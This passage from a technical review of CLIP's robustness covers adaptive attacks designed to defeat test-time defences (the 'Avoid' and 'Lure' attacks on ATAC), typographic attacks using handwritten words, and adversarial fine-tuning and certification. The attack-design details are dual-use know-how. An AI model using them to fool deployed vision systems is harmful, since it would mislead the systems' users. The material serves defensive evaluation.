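where $\delta_f(x)$ is a change calculated to fool $f$. Nobody has searched for errors of $g$. The altered pictures would be the same if $g$ contained a completely different defence, so this is a static test: a fixed set of inputs, made in advance, that is the same for every defence. It is in fact an accuracy under shift, $A_Q(g)$, where $Q$ is the distribution of pictures altered to fool plain CLIP. The changes stay within the budget, so the result is still an upper bound on the robust accuracy of $g$, but it may be a very loose one.

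In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of how the defence works to design an attack against the model and defence under test. In the simplest case, the attacker runs PGD through the whole system, including the defence. If the defence contains a yes-or-no decision, which gives PGD no useful slope, the attacker replaces that decision with a smooth approximation. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the slopes over many random draws.

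Carlini and colleagues called for adaptive tests in 2019. A year later Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry published *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, in which they broke thirteen defences from leading conferences. Most of the defences' inventors had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but not hard enough. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate the design of adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. Even an adaptive test therefore gives only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, and that bound depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

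### Test-time defences for CLIP

Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to protect CLIP by training it further on attacked pictures, but it takes a lot of compute and usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Several groups have therefore recently tried test-time defences, which process each picture as it arrives and require no retraining.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced a defence called test-time counterattacks (TTC). They found that weak random noise moved an attacked picture's encoding less than a clean picture's. TTC uses this "false stability" as a sign of an attack. It adds noise to each incoming picture and measures how far the encoding moves. If the encoding moves very little, TTC runs a few steps of PGD to change the picture so that its encoding moves as far as possible from where it was. TTC doesn't need the correct label, but it also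 can't ensure that the encoding moves towards the right class. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, found false stability an unreliable sign for some pictures, particularly those from datasets with finely divided categories.

Across 16 datasets, TTC raised average accuracy under PGD from 2.70% to 39.17% at a budget of 1/255, and from 0.09% to 20.63% at 4/255. Xing and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew CLIP's weights but didn't know about the counterattack. They acknowledged that adaptive attacks had defeated test-time defences of older models and sketched one that might defeat theirs, but gave no results for it.

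ATAC, Su and Balogh's defence, changes a picture's encoding instead of the picture itself. It makes five altered copies of the picture, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction, and compares their encodings with the unaltered picture's. Because attacks are sensitive to such alterations, the differences mostly point in the same direction for an attacked picture, but in scattered directions for a clean one. When the differences are aligned closely enough, ATAC averages them to estimate the direction back to the picture's original meaning and shifts the encoding that way.

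On 13 datasets at 4/255, ATAC scored an average of 80.94% against ordinary PGD, while undefended CLIP scored 0.11%. ATAC's accuracy on clean pictures was only 60.20%. The 80.94% can't be ATAC's robust accuracy, because an attacker who left every picture unchanged would have caused about twice as many errors as PGD did.

Su and Balogh noticed the contradiction and suspected that PGD leaves a trace that ATAC can follow back, because the attack pushes the encoding directly away from the correct class. To test this, they varied the attack on six datasets where ATAC had averaged 81.36%. Raising the budget to 127.5/255, which permits drastic changes, increased ATAC's accuracy to 88.74%. Stopping PGD as soon as it had fooled CLIP lowered accuracy to 54.13%, and aiming for a particular wrong class lowered it to 35.44%. None of these attacks used knowledge of ATAC. AutoAttack includes targeted attacks,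 but as a whole it didn't expose the problem. ATAC scored 60.23% under it at 4/255, slightly above its clean accuracy of 59.14% in the same experiment.

Su and Balogh then designed two adaptive attacks that use full knowledge of ATAC. The first, Avoid, searches for a change that makes CLIP answer wrongly but keeps the differences scattered, so that ATAC doesn't apply its correction. The second, Lure, makes the differences line up so that ATAC does apply its correction, and searches for a change that still produces a wrong answer afterward. They ran corresponding attacks against TTC, including one based on Xing and colleagues' proposal. The table gives average accuracy on six datasets at 4/255.

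| Defence | Ordinary PGD | Avoid | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.46% | 2.78% | 1.28% |
| ATAC | 76.67% | 24.25% | 7.21% |

ATAC lost more than 90% of its measured accuracy. The adaptive scores for individual datasets are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests that Su and Balogh tested only about 240 images from each. Even so, a sampling error of a point or two is small compared with a drop of 69 points.

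Su and Balogh read the results more favourably. They stress that ATAC keeps "nontrivial robustness", does better than TTC, and takes longer to attack (about 0.65 seconds per picture for Lure, compared with 0.15 seconds for TTC). Both statements are correct for these attacks, but 0.65 seconds is not much of an obstacle, since an attacker could alter a thousand pictures in about 11 minutes. They also go too far in describing the remaining accuracy as what survives in worst-case conditions. Their attacks took only ten steps, so 7.21% is another upper bound on worst-case accuracy. An attacker who tried both Lure and Avoid on every picture might already push accuracy below that.

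### Tests of the 2026 defences

Wang, Zhang and colleagues included an adaptive test of their defence, Backdoor as Probe (BaP). A backdoor is normally a hidden reaction that an attacker plants in a model. BaP plants one for defence by editing a layer of CLIP to react strongly to the kind of internal shift that attacks cause. If the reaction passes a threshold, BaP adjusts the picture to move its encoding away from its current position, then towards the region that clean pictures usually occupy. On 16 datasets at 1/255, BaP raised average accuracy under PGD from 1.0% to 52.3%.

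The adaptive attack is designed to fool the edited model while keeping the reaction below the threshold. On ImageNet at 1/255, it reduced BaP's accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. That is a much smaller loss than ATAC's, but the attacker's budget was also a quarter the size. The attack also doesn't account for the repair step. In this it resembles Avoid, but Lure, which accounted for the correction, caused most of the accuracy loss in ATAC. The result also depended on how much weight the attack gave to evading the detector. BaP scored 34.0% with a tenth of the weight and 34.7% with ten times the weight. An attacker could try all these settings on each picture and keep whichever works, so 27.2% probably overstates BaP's accuracy even against this type of attack.

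Malik and colleagues did not test their defence, ReACT-CLIP, adaptively. It adds weak and strong noise to a picture and compares how far each moves the encoding, which helps determine whether and how strongly to correct the encoding. They tested it with PGD of 10 and 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, but calculated every attack against plain CLIP. They say the published tests of TTC and five other defences follow the same convention. One of the five comes from *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which warns that test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them.

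Malik and colleagues argue that the convention reflects practice, since an attacker may have the public CLIP model without knowing what a user has added to it. This threat model is reasonable for some attackers, but it stops applying once the attacker learns about the defence, and the code for ReACT-CLIP is public.

Malik and colleagues did fix another error in earlier tests, which they call label leakage. Some researchers attack every test picture, including those that CLIP already misclassifies. PGD then pushes the encoding of a misclassified picture further from the correct class, and a defence that reverses the push can overshoot into that class. The test counts this as a success, although CLIP never classified the picture correctly. With strong enough correction, this raised the measured accuracy of one type of defence to as much as 85.3%, although plain CLIP's clean accuracy was 66.5%.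 When Malik and colleagues applied the correction to the same misclassified pictures without attacking them first, almost none became correct. They therefore attack only the pictures that CLIP classifies correctly.

With this fix, ReACT-CLIP averaged 58.47% accuracy on 12 datasets at a budget of 1/255, 61.04% at 4/255 and 59.83% at 16/255. Malik and colleagues present this steadiness as a strength, and other defences do collapse at the larger budgets in the same test. But true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget also allows every smaller attack, so the figures for 4/255 and 16/255 are too high. Malik and colleagues explain that the weakest attacks are the hardest to tell from clean pictures, so ReACT-CLIP leaves some of them uncorrected. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 would therefore do better by using only 1/255.

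## CLIP and its rivals measured both ways

Most studies of CLIP's robustness test either natural shift or attack, but not both. Papers on test-time defences attack CLIP, but generally compare it only with other versions of CLIP. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models under natural shift. The CLIP models were more robust to six of ten kinds of natural variation, including unusual size, colour and texture, but less robust to unusual poses and partly visible objects. The paper does not list attacks among the dimensions of robustness it evaluates.

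Wang, Jia and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same models. Their benchmark, RoZ (Robustness on Zero-shot), contains the seven natural shifts from Taori and colleagues, three synthetic shifts and 11 attacks. They tested six CLIP models and four standard ImageNet networks. The standard networks are two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a picture into square patches and process them together. Each standard network has a CLIP counterpart with nearly the same architecture, so differences between the two come mostly from training.

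### Natural and synthetic shift

The table shows accuracy for the smallest ResNet, the stronger of the two transformers, and ResNet-50x16. ResNet-50x16 is the largest CLIP model in the study and has no standard counterpart.

| Test set | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, CLIP | ResNet-50x16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (standard test) | 76.13% | 59.85% | 84.20% | 66.94% | 70.67% |
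| ImageNetV2 | 62.70% | 52.64% | 74.13% | 62.52% | 64.14% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.05% | 60.51% | 50.89% | 77.82% | 79.18% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.20% | 35.46% | 38.10% | 48.47% | 50.66% |
| ObjectNet | 35.77% | 39.82% | 51.12% | 53.45% | 58.86% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.81% | 22.75% | 50.64% | 49.39% | 56.41% |

The CLIP ResNet-50 is 16 points less accurate than the standard one on ImageNet, but 25 points more accurate on ImageNet-R and 13 on sketches. All the CLIP models have higher effective robustness than the standard models, measured against ImageNet accuracy.

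Wang, Jia and colleagues also write that CLIP has higher accuracy than the standard models on every natural shift except ImageNetV2. Their figures support this only for the ResNets. The standard ViT-B/16 also beats its CLIP counterpart on ImageNet-A and both video sets, and the CLIP ViT-B/32 clearly beats the standard version only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. So in plain accuracy, CLIP reliably beats its counterparts on drawings and other renditions, but the result on photographs depends on which models are compared.

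CLIP loses its lead when the shift is synthetic. Averaged over the 15 kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C, the CLIP ResNet-50 scored 26.7% and the standard one 39.2%. The CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 43.9% and the standard one 60.1%. Much of this gap comes from CLIP's lower clean accuracy, since the CLIP ResNet-50 kept 45% of its clean accuracy and the standard one 51%. But CLIP shows no sign here of the advantage it has on sketches.

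### The same models under attack

For the attacks, Wang, Jia and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures and a budget of 8/255. The table gives one attack of each main type. The one-step attack is the method Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, and the iterative attack repeats it in small steps, much like PGD. Both use the model's weights. For the transferred attack, the researchers calculated the changes on a different network, a ResNet-152, and then tested every model on the altered pictures. The black-box attack uses only the model's output probabilities and makes many queries to estimate whether to raise or lower pixel values. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the table gives the median size of that change, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

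| Test | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, CLIP | ResNet-50x16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 8.3% | 5.9% | 16.1% | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| Iterative attack | 0.1% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Transferred iterative attack | 56.2% | 54.3% | 80.2% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Black-box attack (NES) | 57.9% | 30.5% | 75.5% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| Median smallest change (DeepFool) | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.0040 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |

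One step out of 255 is about 0.004 on this scale. DeepFool therefore fooled the standard ResNet-50 on a typical picture with a change of half a step per pixel value, and the CLIP version with a twentieth of a step. Both changes are too small for an ordinary image file to record.

Prompt wording made little difference under attack. Wang, Jia and colleagues searched automatically for better wording for CLIP's class prompts. With the new prompts, the CLIP ResNet-50's score rose from 30.5% to 31.9% under the black-box attack and stayed at 0% under the iterative one.

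They conclude that CLIP is more vulnerable to attack than standard ImageNet models. This claim is stronger than saying that CLIP isn't robust to attack, and some rows of the table don't support it.

### Which differences survive

The iterative attack can't rank the models, because an attacker with the weights and a budget of 8/255 defeats every model in the study. With 1,000 pictures, 0.1% is a single picture. The row shows only that CLIP's accuracy on sketches gave it no protection against this attack.

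CLIP's lower clean accuracy complicates the comparison in the other rows, but attack success rates correct for it. A model's success rate can be estimated as 1 minus the ratio of its score to its clean accuracy on the full validation set. After this correction, the CLIP versions still do worse than the standard ones under the black-box attack. The success rate is about 24% for the standard ResNet-50 and 49% for the CLIP version, about 10% for the standard ViT-B/16 and 36% for the CLIP version, and about 31% for the largest CLIP model.

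The difference under transferred attacks does not hold when results are measured relative to clean accuracy. The standard ViT-B/16 leads its CLIP counterpart by almost 16 points, but both keep about 95% of their clean accuracy. The CLIP ResNet-50 keeps 91% and the standard one only 74%, which would make CLIP more robust. However, the altered pictures were made using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152, a close relative of the standard ResNet-50, so they were probably better suited to fooling it. This is also a static test, because every model received the same altered pictures.

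The DeepFool distances may depend on clean accuracy too. Wang, Jia and colleagues took the median over "all samples", and if that includes pictures the model already misclassifies, their distances count as zero. About 40% of the values for the CLIP ResNet-50 would then be zero, compared with 24% for the standard one, which would lower CLIP's median. But this can't explain the whole gap, because CLIP's ResNet-50x16 has a clean accuracy only about 5 points below the standard ResNet-50's, yet its median distance is only a quarter as large.

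The black-box scores are also wrong in one place, because the standard ResNet-50's reported accuracy is 57.9% when it can't be above 50%. When the same attack searched for the smallest successful change to each picture, the median was 0.027. The budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, so at least half the pictures can be attacked successfully within it. Wang, Jia and colleagues gave the attack 20 rounds to find the smallest changes but only 12 at the fixed budget, which probably explains why it missed some. The standard model still looks harder to attack this way than the CLIP version, whose median was 0.003.

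On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, some of the black-box results reverse. The standard ResNet-50 scored 1.1% and the CLIP version 17.7%, while for ResNet-101 the scores were 3.0% and 33.9%. The standard transformers stayed ahead of their CLIP counterparts. This experiment also shows that a weak attack can badly overstate robustness. The standard ViT-B/16 scored 91.1% under the iterative attack but 0% under DeepFool at the same budget, so its robust accuracy is 0%.

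The results suggest that none of these models, CLIP or standard, can withstand an attacker who has the weights. On ImageNet, CLIP also seems easier to fool than the standard models when the attacker can only send queries, and smaller changes are enough to fool it. Given the CIFAR-10 results, neither difference holds in general. The main finding, which doesn't depend on these differences, is that CLIP's large gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch came with no measurable gain in robust accuracy.

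### Larger and newer CLIP models

The CLIP models in RoZ are small by present standards, and even the largest has a clean accuracy of only 70.67%. Later papers on defences report undefended CLIP's performance under attack, usually as a baseline. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports nearly the same averages over 14 datasets as Su and Balogh did over 13, at a quarter of the budget. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of CLIP on ImageNet. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested models as large as OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14.

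| Source | Model | Test pictures | Attack and budget | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Balogh | ViT-B/32 | 13 datasets | PGD, 4/255 | 62.57% | 0.11% |
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | CLIP | 14 datasets | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 62.03% | 0.05% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | PGD, 1/255 | 57.8% | 0.2% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | PGD, 1/255 | 63.9% | 0.0% |
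| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | PGD, 1/255 | 68.1% | 0.6% |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | Part of AutoAttack, 2/255 | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | Part of AutoAttack, 2/255 | 77.2% | 0.0% |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | ViT-g/14 | ImageNet | Part of AutoAttack, 2/255 | 77.8% | 0.0% |

The 0.6% for ViT-L/14 is slightly higher than the scores of the two smaller models in the same test, but this does not show that size improves robustness. The test used only ten steps of PGD at the smallest common budget, and a stronger attack with twice the budget reduced the same architecture's score to 0.0%.

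The models in the last three rows classify about as many ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly as a standard ResNet-50, or slightly more, but under attack they lose practically all of them to changes of at most two steps out of 255, so low clean accuracy does not explain their failure. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not train robust versions of the very largest image encoders, such as OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG/14, because of the computation required.

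The attacker doesn't always need to know which CLIP model is in use. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) showed that one fixed pattern, added to many pictures, can mislead a wide range of CLIP encoders and systems built on them.

### Written words as an attack

CLIP is also vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone misleads the model by writing a word in the picture. Standard ImageNet models almost entirely lack this weakness. The attack requires no access to the model and no calculation. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP recognised an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

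The weakness comes from CLIP's training on pictures and text together. Some units in the network respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls this degree of abstraction a possible "double-edged sword" and the source of a kind of attack that its researchers believed earlier systems had not faced. Connecting a photograph with a more symbolic version of the same thing probably helps CLIP recognise drawings. If so, part of what helps CLIP under natural shift also makes it vulnerable to this attack.

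Wang, Jia and colleagues measured the effect by adding the name of a random wrong class at the same eight places in each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. They call the result ImageNet-T. An attack succeeds if the model answers with the written class.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-T | Answers with the written class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.13% | 68.66% | 0.03% |
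| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.85% | 22.61% | 40.42% |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.20% | 80.05% | 0.02% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.94% | 45.59% | 25.07% |
| ResNet-50x16, CLIP | 70.67% | 27.99% | 50.22% |

Low clean accuracy and scores near zero cannot explain this difference. The standard ResNet-50 lost 7 points, presumably because the words covered parts of the picture, and it almost never gave the written answer. The CLIP version lost 37 points. The largest CLIP model was misled most often, but one study of four ResNets and two transformers is not enough to show that larger models are generally misled more often.

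Results on a smaller set made from CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. CLIP's ResNet-50 fell to 0.22% accuracy, but the standard ResNet-50 also fell, to 13.90%, even though it gave the written answer for only 8% of the pictures. The four words on each tiny picture probably hide much of the object. This makes the headline average gap of 34.7 points between CLIP and standard models less convincing, because it covers both sets.

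ImageNet-T is a static test, because the words are random and the same for every model. An attacker who tried several words and positions on each picture could only do better. But printed class names at eight fixed places aren't much like anything a camera would capture. *SCAM* (2025) introduced a more realistic set, for which nine people used their own smartphones to photograph objects with handwritten words. Each scene also has a matching photograph without the word, so researchers can isolate the word's effect. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), the 99 vision-language models tested on SCAM lost 26% of accuracy on average, and the weakness persists across model sizes.

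### Models trained against attacks, tested on natural shift

If the two kinds of robustness had a common cause, models built to resist attack should do well under natural shift. Developers usually build such models with adversarial training, attacking the model throughout training and teaching it the correct labels for the attacked pictures. Taori and colleagues had many of these models in their testbed.

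These models did show effective robustness on the two stricter video tests, which count the worst answer among neighbouring frames. It averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, and adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when the picture changes slightly.

However, the models lost ordinary accuracy in exchange. For ResNet-50 networks, average relative robustness was $-8.5$ points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and $-0.7$ points on YTBB-Robust, meaning that a plain ResNet-50 classified more videos correctly even when scored on its worst frame in each. The adversarially trained network lost less accuracy between the first frame and the worst one, mainly because its accuracy on the first frame was lower.

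Adversarial training helped little or not at all on most other natural shifts, but ImageNet-R is an exception. One adversarially trained model reached an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7 points, so it was better at recognising paintings and sculptures than the network it came from. Taori and colleagues also report that AdvProp, another method that uses attacked pictures in training, produced the most accurate model on ImageNet-R without extra data, at 57.8%. Training against attacks can therefore help with natural shift, but only on particular shifts, and it often lowers accuracy.

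### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Repeating all of CLIP's training with attacks would take a huge amount of computation, so researchers apply adversarial fine-tuning to the finished model. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) credits TeCoA, a 2023 method, as the first to do this for zero-shot classification. For each labelled picture, TeCoA searches for the change within the budget that most increases the classification loss, then adjusts the image encoder, but not the text encoder, to reduce that loss.

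The drawback is that TeCoA teaches the encoder to separate the classes in its fine-tuning data, and the encoder can lose some of what CLIP knew about everything else. FARE, introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), tries to avoid this by using no labels at all. Let $g_0$ be CLIP's original image encoder and $g$ the one in training. FARE minimises

$$\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\big\|g_0(x_i)-g(x_i+\delta_i)\big\|^2,$$

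where $x_i$ is a training picture and $\delta_i$ the change that the attacker adds to it. The new encoder should give an attacked picture the same encoding that the original gave the clean one.

In *Robust CLIP*'s tests on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, an attack moved the original CLIP's encodings by an average squared distance of 903.8. With a TeCoA encoder trained at this budget, the encodings of attacked pictures were 335.0 from the original clean encodings, but those of clean pictures were already 292.7 away. For FARE the two distances were 81.9 and 47.6. Because FARE's encodings stay close to the original ones, developers can put a FARE encoder into a larger system such as LLaVA without retraining the rest.

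How much fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy depends heavily on the test. Abad Rocamora and colleagues got the following results with FARE on ImageNet at 2/255.

| Model | Clean, original | Attacked, original | Clean, FARE | Attacked, FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 47.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.2% | 0.0% | 76.8% | 48.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 41.8% |

This looks like an excellent trade-off, although attacks still make ViT-H/14 misclassify more than a third of the pictures it would otherwise get right. The researchers suggest that ViT-g/14 did worse because they trained it with smaller batches. They used only the first two attacks in AutoAttack, so all the scores under attack could be somewhat too high.

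Su and Balogh report much worse results for a smaller model, ViT-B/32, on 13 other datasets at 4/255.

| ViT-B/32 | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.57% | 0.11% |
| TeCoA | 35.63% | 8.54% |
| PMG-AFT | 37.93% | 9.87% |
| FARE | 46.50% | 4.14% |

TeCoA lowered clean accuracy by 27 points and raised robust accuracy by about 8. PMG-AFT, a successor that uses the original CLIP to guide the fine-tuning, did slightly better on both. FARE kept more clean accuracy but gained less under attack. Clean accuracy fell most on datasets with finely divided categories. On a dataset of car models, TeCoA's clean accuracy fell from 52.02% to 15.18%, and it scored only 0.41% under attack. On STL10, which has ten everyday classes, its clean accuracy was 81.69% and it scored 31.83% under attack.

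The two experiments differ in model size, budget and datasets, so they don't show which difference matters most. But a good result on ImageNet doesn't guarantee one elsewhere, and CLIP's main attraction is zero-shot use on many different tasks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* found that fine-tuning against attacks usually doesn't help under natural shift either.

Newer methods try to improve robustness while losing less clean accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* replaces labelled pictures with captioned web pictures, like those CLIP originally learned from, and penalises large changes to the encodings. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) arranges the classes in trees, from broad categories to narrow ones. It beats a recent competitor by only 1 point on clean accuracy and 1.5 points on robust accuracy, so progress is currently fairly slow. Larger encoders did better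 on both measures in that study, but only after adversarial fine-tuning.

All these methods protect the image encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied the same idea to CLIP's text encoder with LEAF, a method that trains the encoder to give a sentence the same encoding after an attacker changes one character. With ViT-L/14, accuracy at sorting news items by topic under a one-character attack rose from 44.7% to 60.1%, while accuracy on attacked pictures stayed at 0.0%. Making only the image encoder robust gave 47.6% on attacked pictures and 44.5% on attacked text. With both encoders fine-tuned, the model scored 46.0% on attacked pictures and 63.2% on attacked text. Robustness to attack did not carry over even from one of CLIP's encoders to the other. The researchers did not test an attacker who changes the picture and the text together.

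## When an average says something about the worst case

CLIP can recognise most of the pictures in a sketch collection, yet an attacker who has its weights can make it misclassify almost any picture. This is partly because, for any classifier of large pictures, a change that an attacker calculates has far more effect than a random change of the same size. The geometry behind this difference also means that one kind of average does limit what an attacker can achieve.

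### Why a chosen change beats a random one

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of $d$ pixel values by a weight of $+1$ or $-1$, adds up the results, and answers "panda" if the total is above zero. If a separate coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by $\epsilon$, the changes to the total mostly cancel, but their variances add up to $\epsilon^2 d$, so the total typically moves by about $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction to lower the total, which then falls by $\epsilon d$.

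The attacker's advantage is therefore a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $d=224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ values, so the factor is about 388. A chosen change of one step out of 255 moves the total as far as a typical random change of 388 steps, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

Suppose the panda's total is ten times as large as a typical random movement at some $\epsilon$. Random changes of size $\epsilon$ flip the answer about once in $10^{23}$ tries, so no practical random test would catch a failure. The attacker needs changes only 10/388 as large to flip it, or about 2.6% of $\epsilon$.

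*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a similar relation for linear classifiers with any weights. It also covers an attacker limited to a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, who needs a change $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. With 1% of the dimensions, the change must be about ten times as long, but this is still far shorter than random noise would have to be.

Deep networks aren't linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of attacks. It followed straight lines through the space of pictures and located every point where a network's output bends. There were more bends in the direction of an attack than in random directions, whereas the linear explanation predicts that a picture and its attacked version lie on the same straight piece. But the boundary between two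 classes can be fairly flat despite many small bends, and researchers can check its position separately.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) did this check in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, and they make the strongest argument that average and worst-case robustness are linked. They make many copies of a correctly classified picture and add fresh Gaussian noise to each copy. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\mu$ be the share of these noisy copies that the model misclassifies.

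If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the picture has. A noisy copy is misclassified when this number exceeds the distance $r$ from the clean picture to the boundary, so

$$\mu=\Phi(-r/\sigma),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

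Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The distance $r$ is the Euclidean length of a change, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

With noise of $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean image. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.54$ away, more than 20 times as far. Occasional mistakes on very noisy images therefore imply an error very close to the clean image.

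Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most distances were close to the flat-boundary prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

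In one of their examples, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle at $\sigma=0.08$. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246 from the original image, and PGD found one at 0.189. However, an attack that allowed any wrong label found an "indri" (a lemur) at 0.024. If that boundary were flat too, about 38% of the noisy copies would be classified as indris. Either the network is very unreliable at this noise level, or that boundary is curved.

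### Which distance the general bound limits

The flat boundary is an approximation, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for error regions of any shape. Among all regions that contain a given share of the noisy copies, one with a flat edge stays farthest from the rest. Let $m_\sigma$ be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. For any classifier with $\mu<1/2$,

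$$m_\sigma\le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

This is the same expression as before, but it bounds the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy copy instead of from the clean picture. Suppose a classifier is right about everything within 5.7 of a clean CIFAR-10 picture and wrong about everything farther away. At $\sigma=0.1$, it misclassifies about 1% of the noisy copies. A typical noisy copy is 0.16 from the nearest error, which is within the bound of 0.23, but the clean picture is 5.7 from the nearest error, about 24 times the bound.

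The theorem alone therefore proves nothing about attacks on clean pictures. For those, Ford and colleagues rely on the observation that boundaries are roughly flat, though there are exceptions. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small, deliberately chosen changes better than an ordinary network but handled noise no better, which they attribute to its boundary not being flat.

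Theorems about clean data exist mostly for artificial distributions. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses points on a high-dimensional sphere and shows that, for any model, the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a result in which even a classifier with no ordinary test errors can have adversarial examples, purely because of how the classes lie relative to each other.

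### How slowly the gains carry over

Where the flat-boundary formula holds, a lower error rate in noise means an attacker has to make a larger change. The gain is small, though, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ |
| One in a million | 4.75σ |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ |

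Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million makes errors in noise 10,000 times rarer but only about doubles the distance. An error rate that low is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need the model to classify about three million noisy copies of a single picture without a mistake.

A small attack that changes each of 150,528 values by 1/255 has a length of 1.52. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, an error rate of one in a million puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.475, less than a third of the attack's length. The classifier with equal-sized weights would need an error rate of around $10^{-52}$ to withstand the attack.

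Training results support a real but narrow link. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy in noise and that training on noisy pictures moderately improved resistance to attack, but the gains did not extend to every synthetic shift. For an ImageNet network, training on noise raised accuracy on pictures with Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at reduced contrast. The same noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of the most heavily speckled pictures when the researchers added the noise directly, but only 10% of the published versions, which JPEG compression had altered almost invisibly.

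Ford and colleagues also suggest checking new defences by measuring their accuracy in noise, which takes little compute. They tested several published defences that stronger attacks had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

The isoperimetric bound shows that frequent errors in noise mean errors are close to the noisy copies, but rare errors in noise don't make a classifier safe. A tiny region of errors right next to the clean picture would hardly affect $\mu$, and an attacker could still find it.

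Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get around this by changing the classifier. Starting from any base classifier $f$, they define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns whichever class $f$ gives most often for noisy copies of the picture:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

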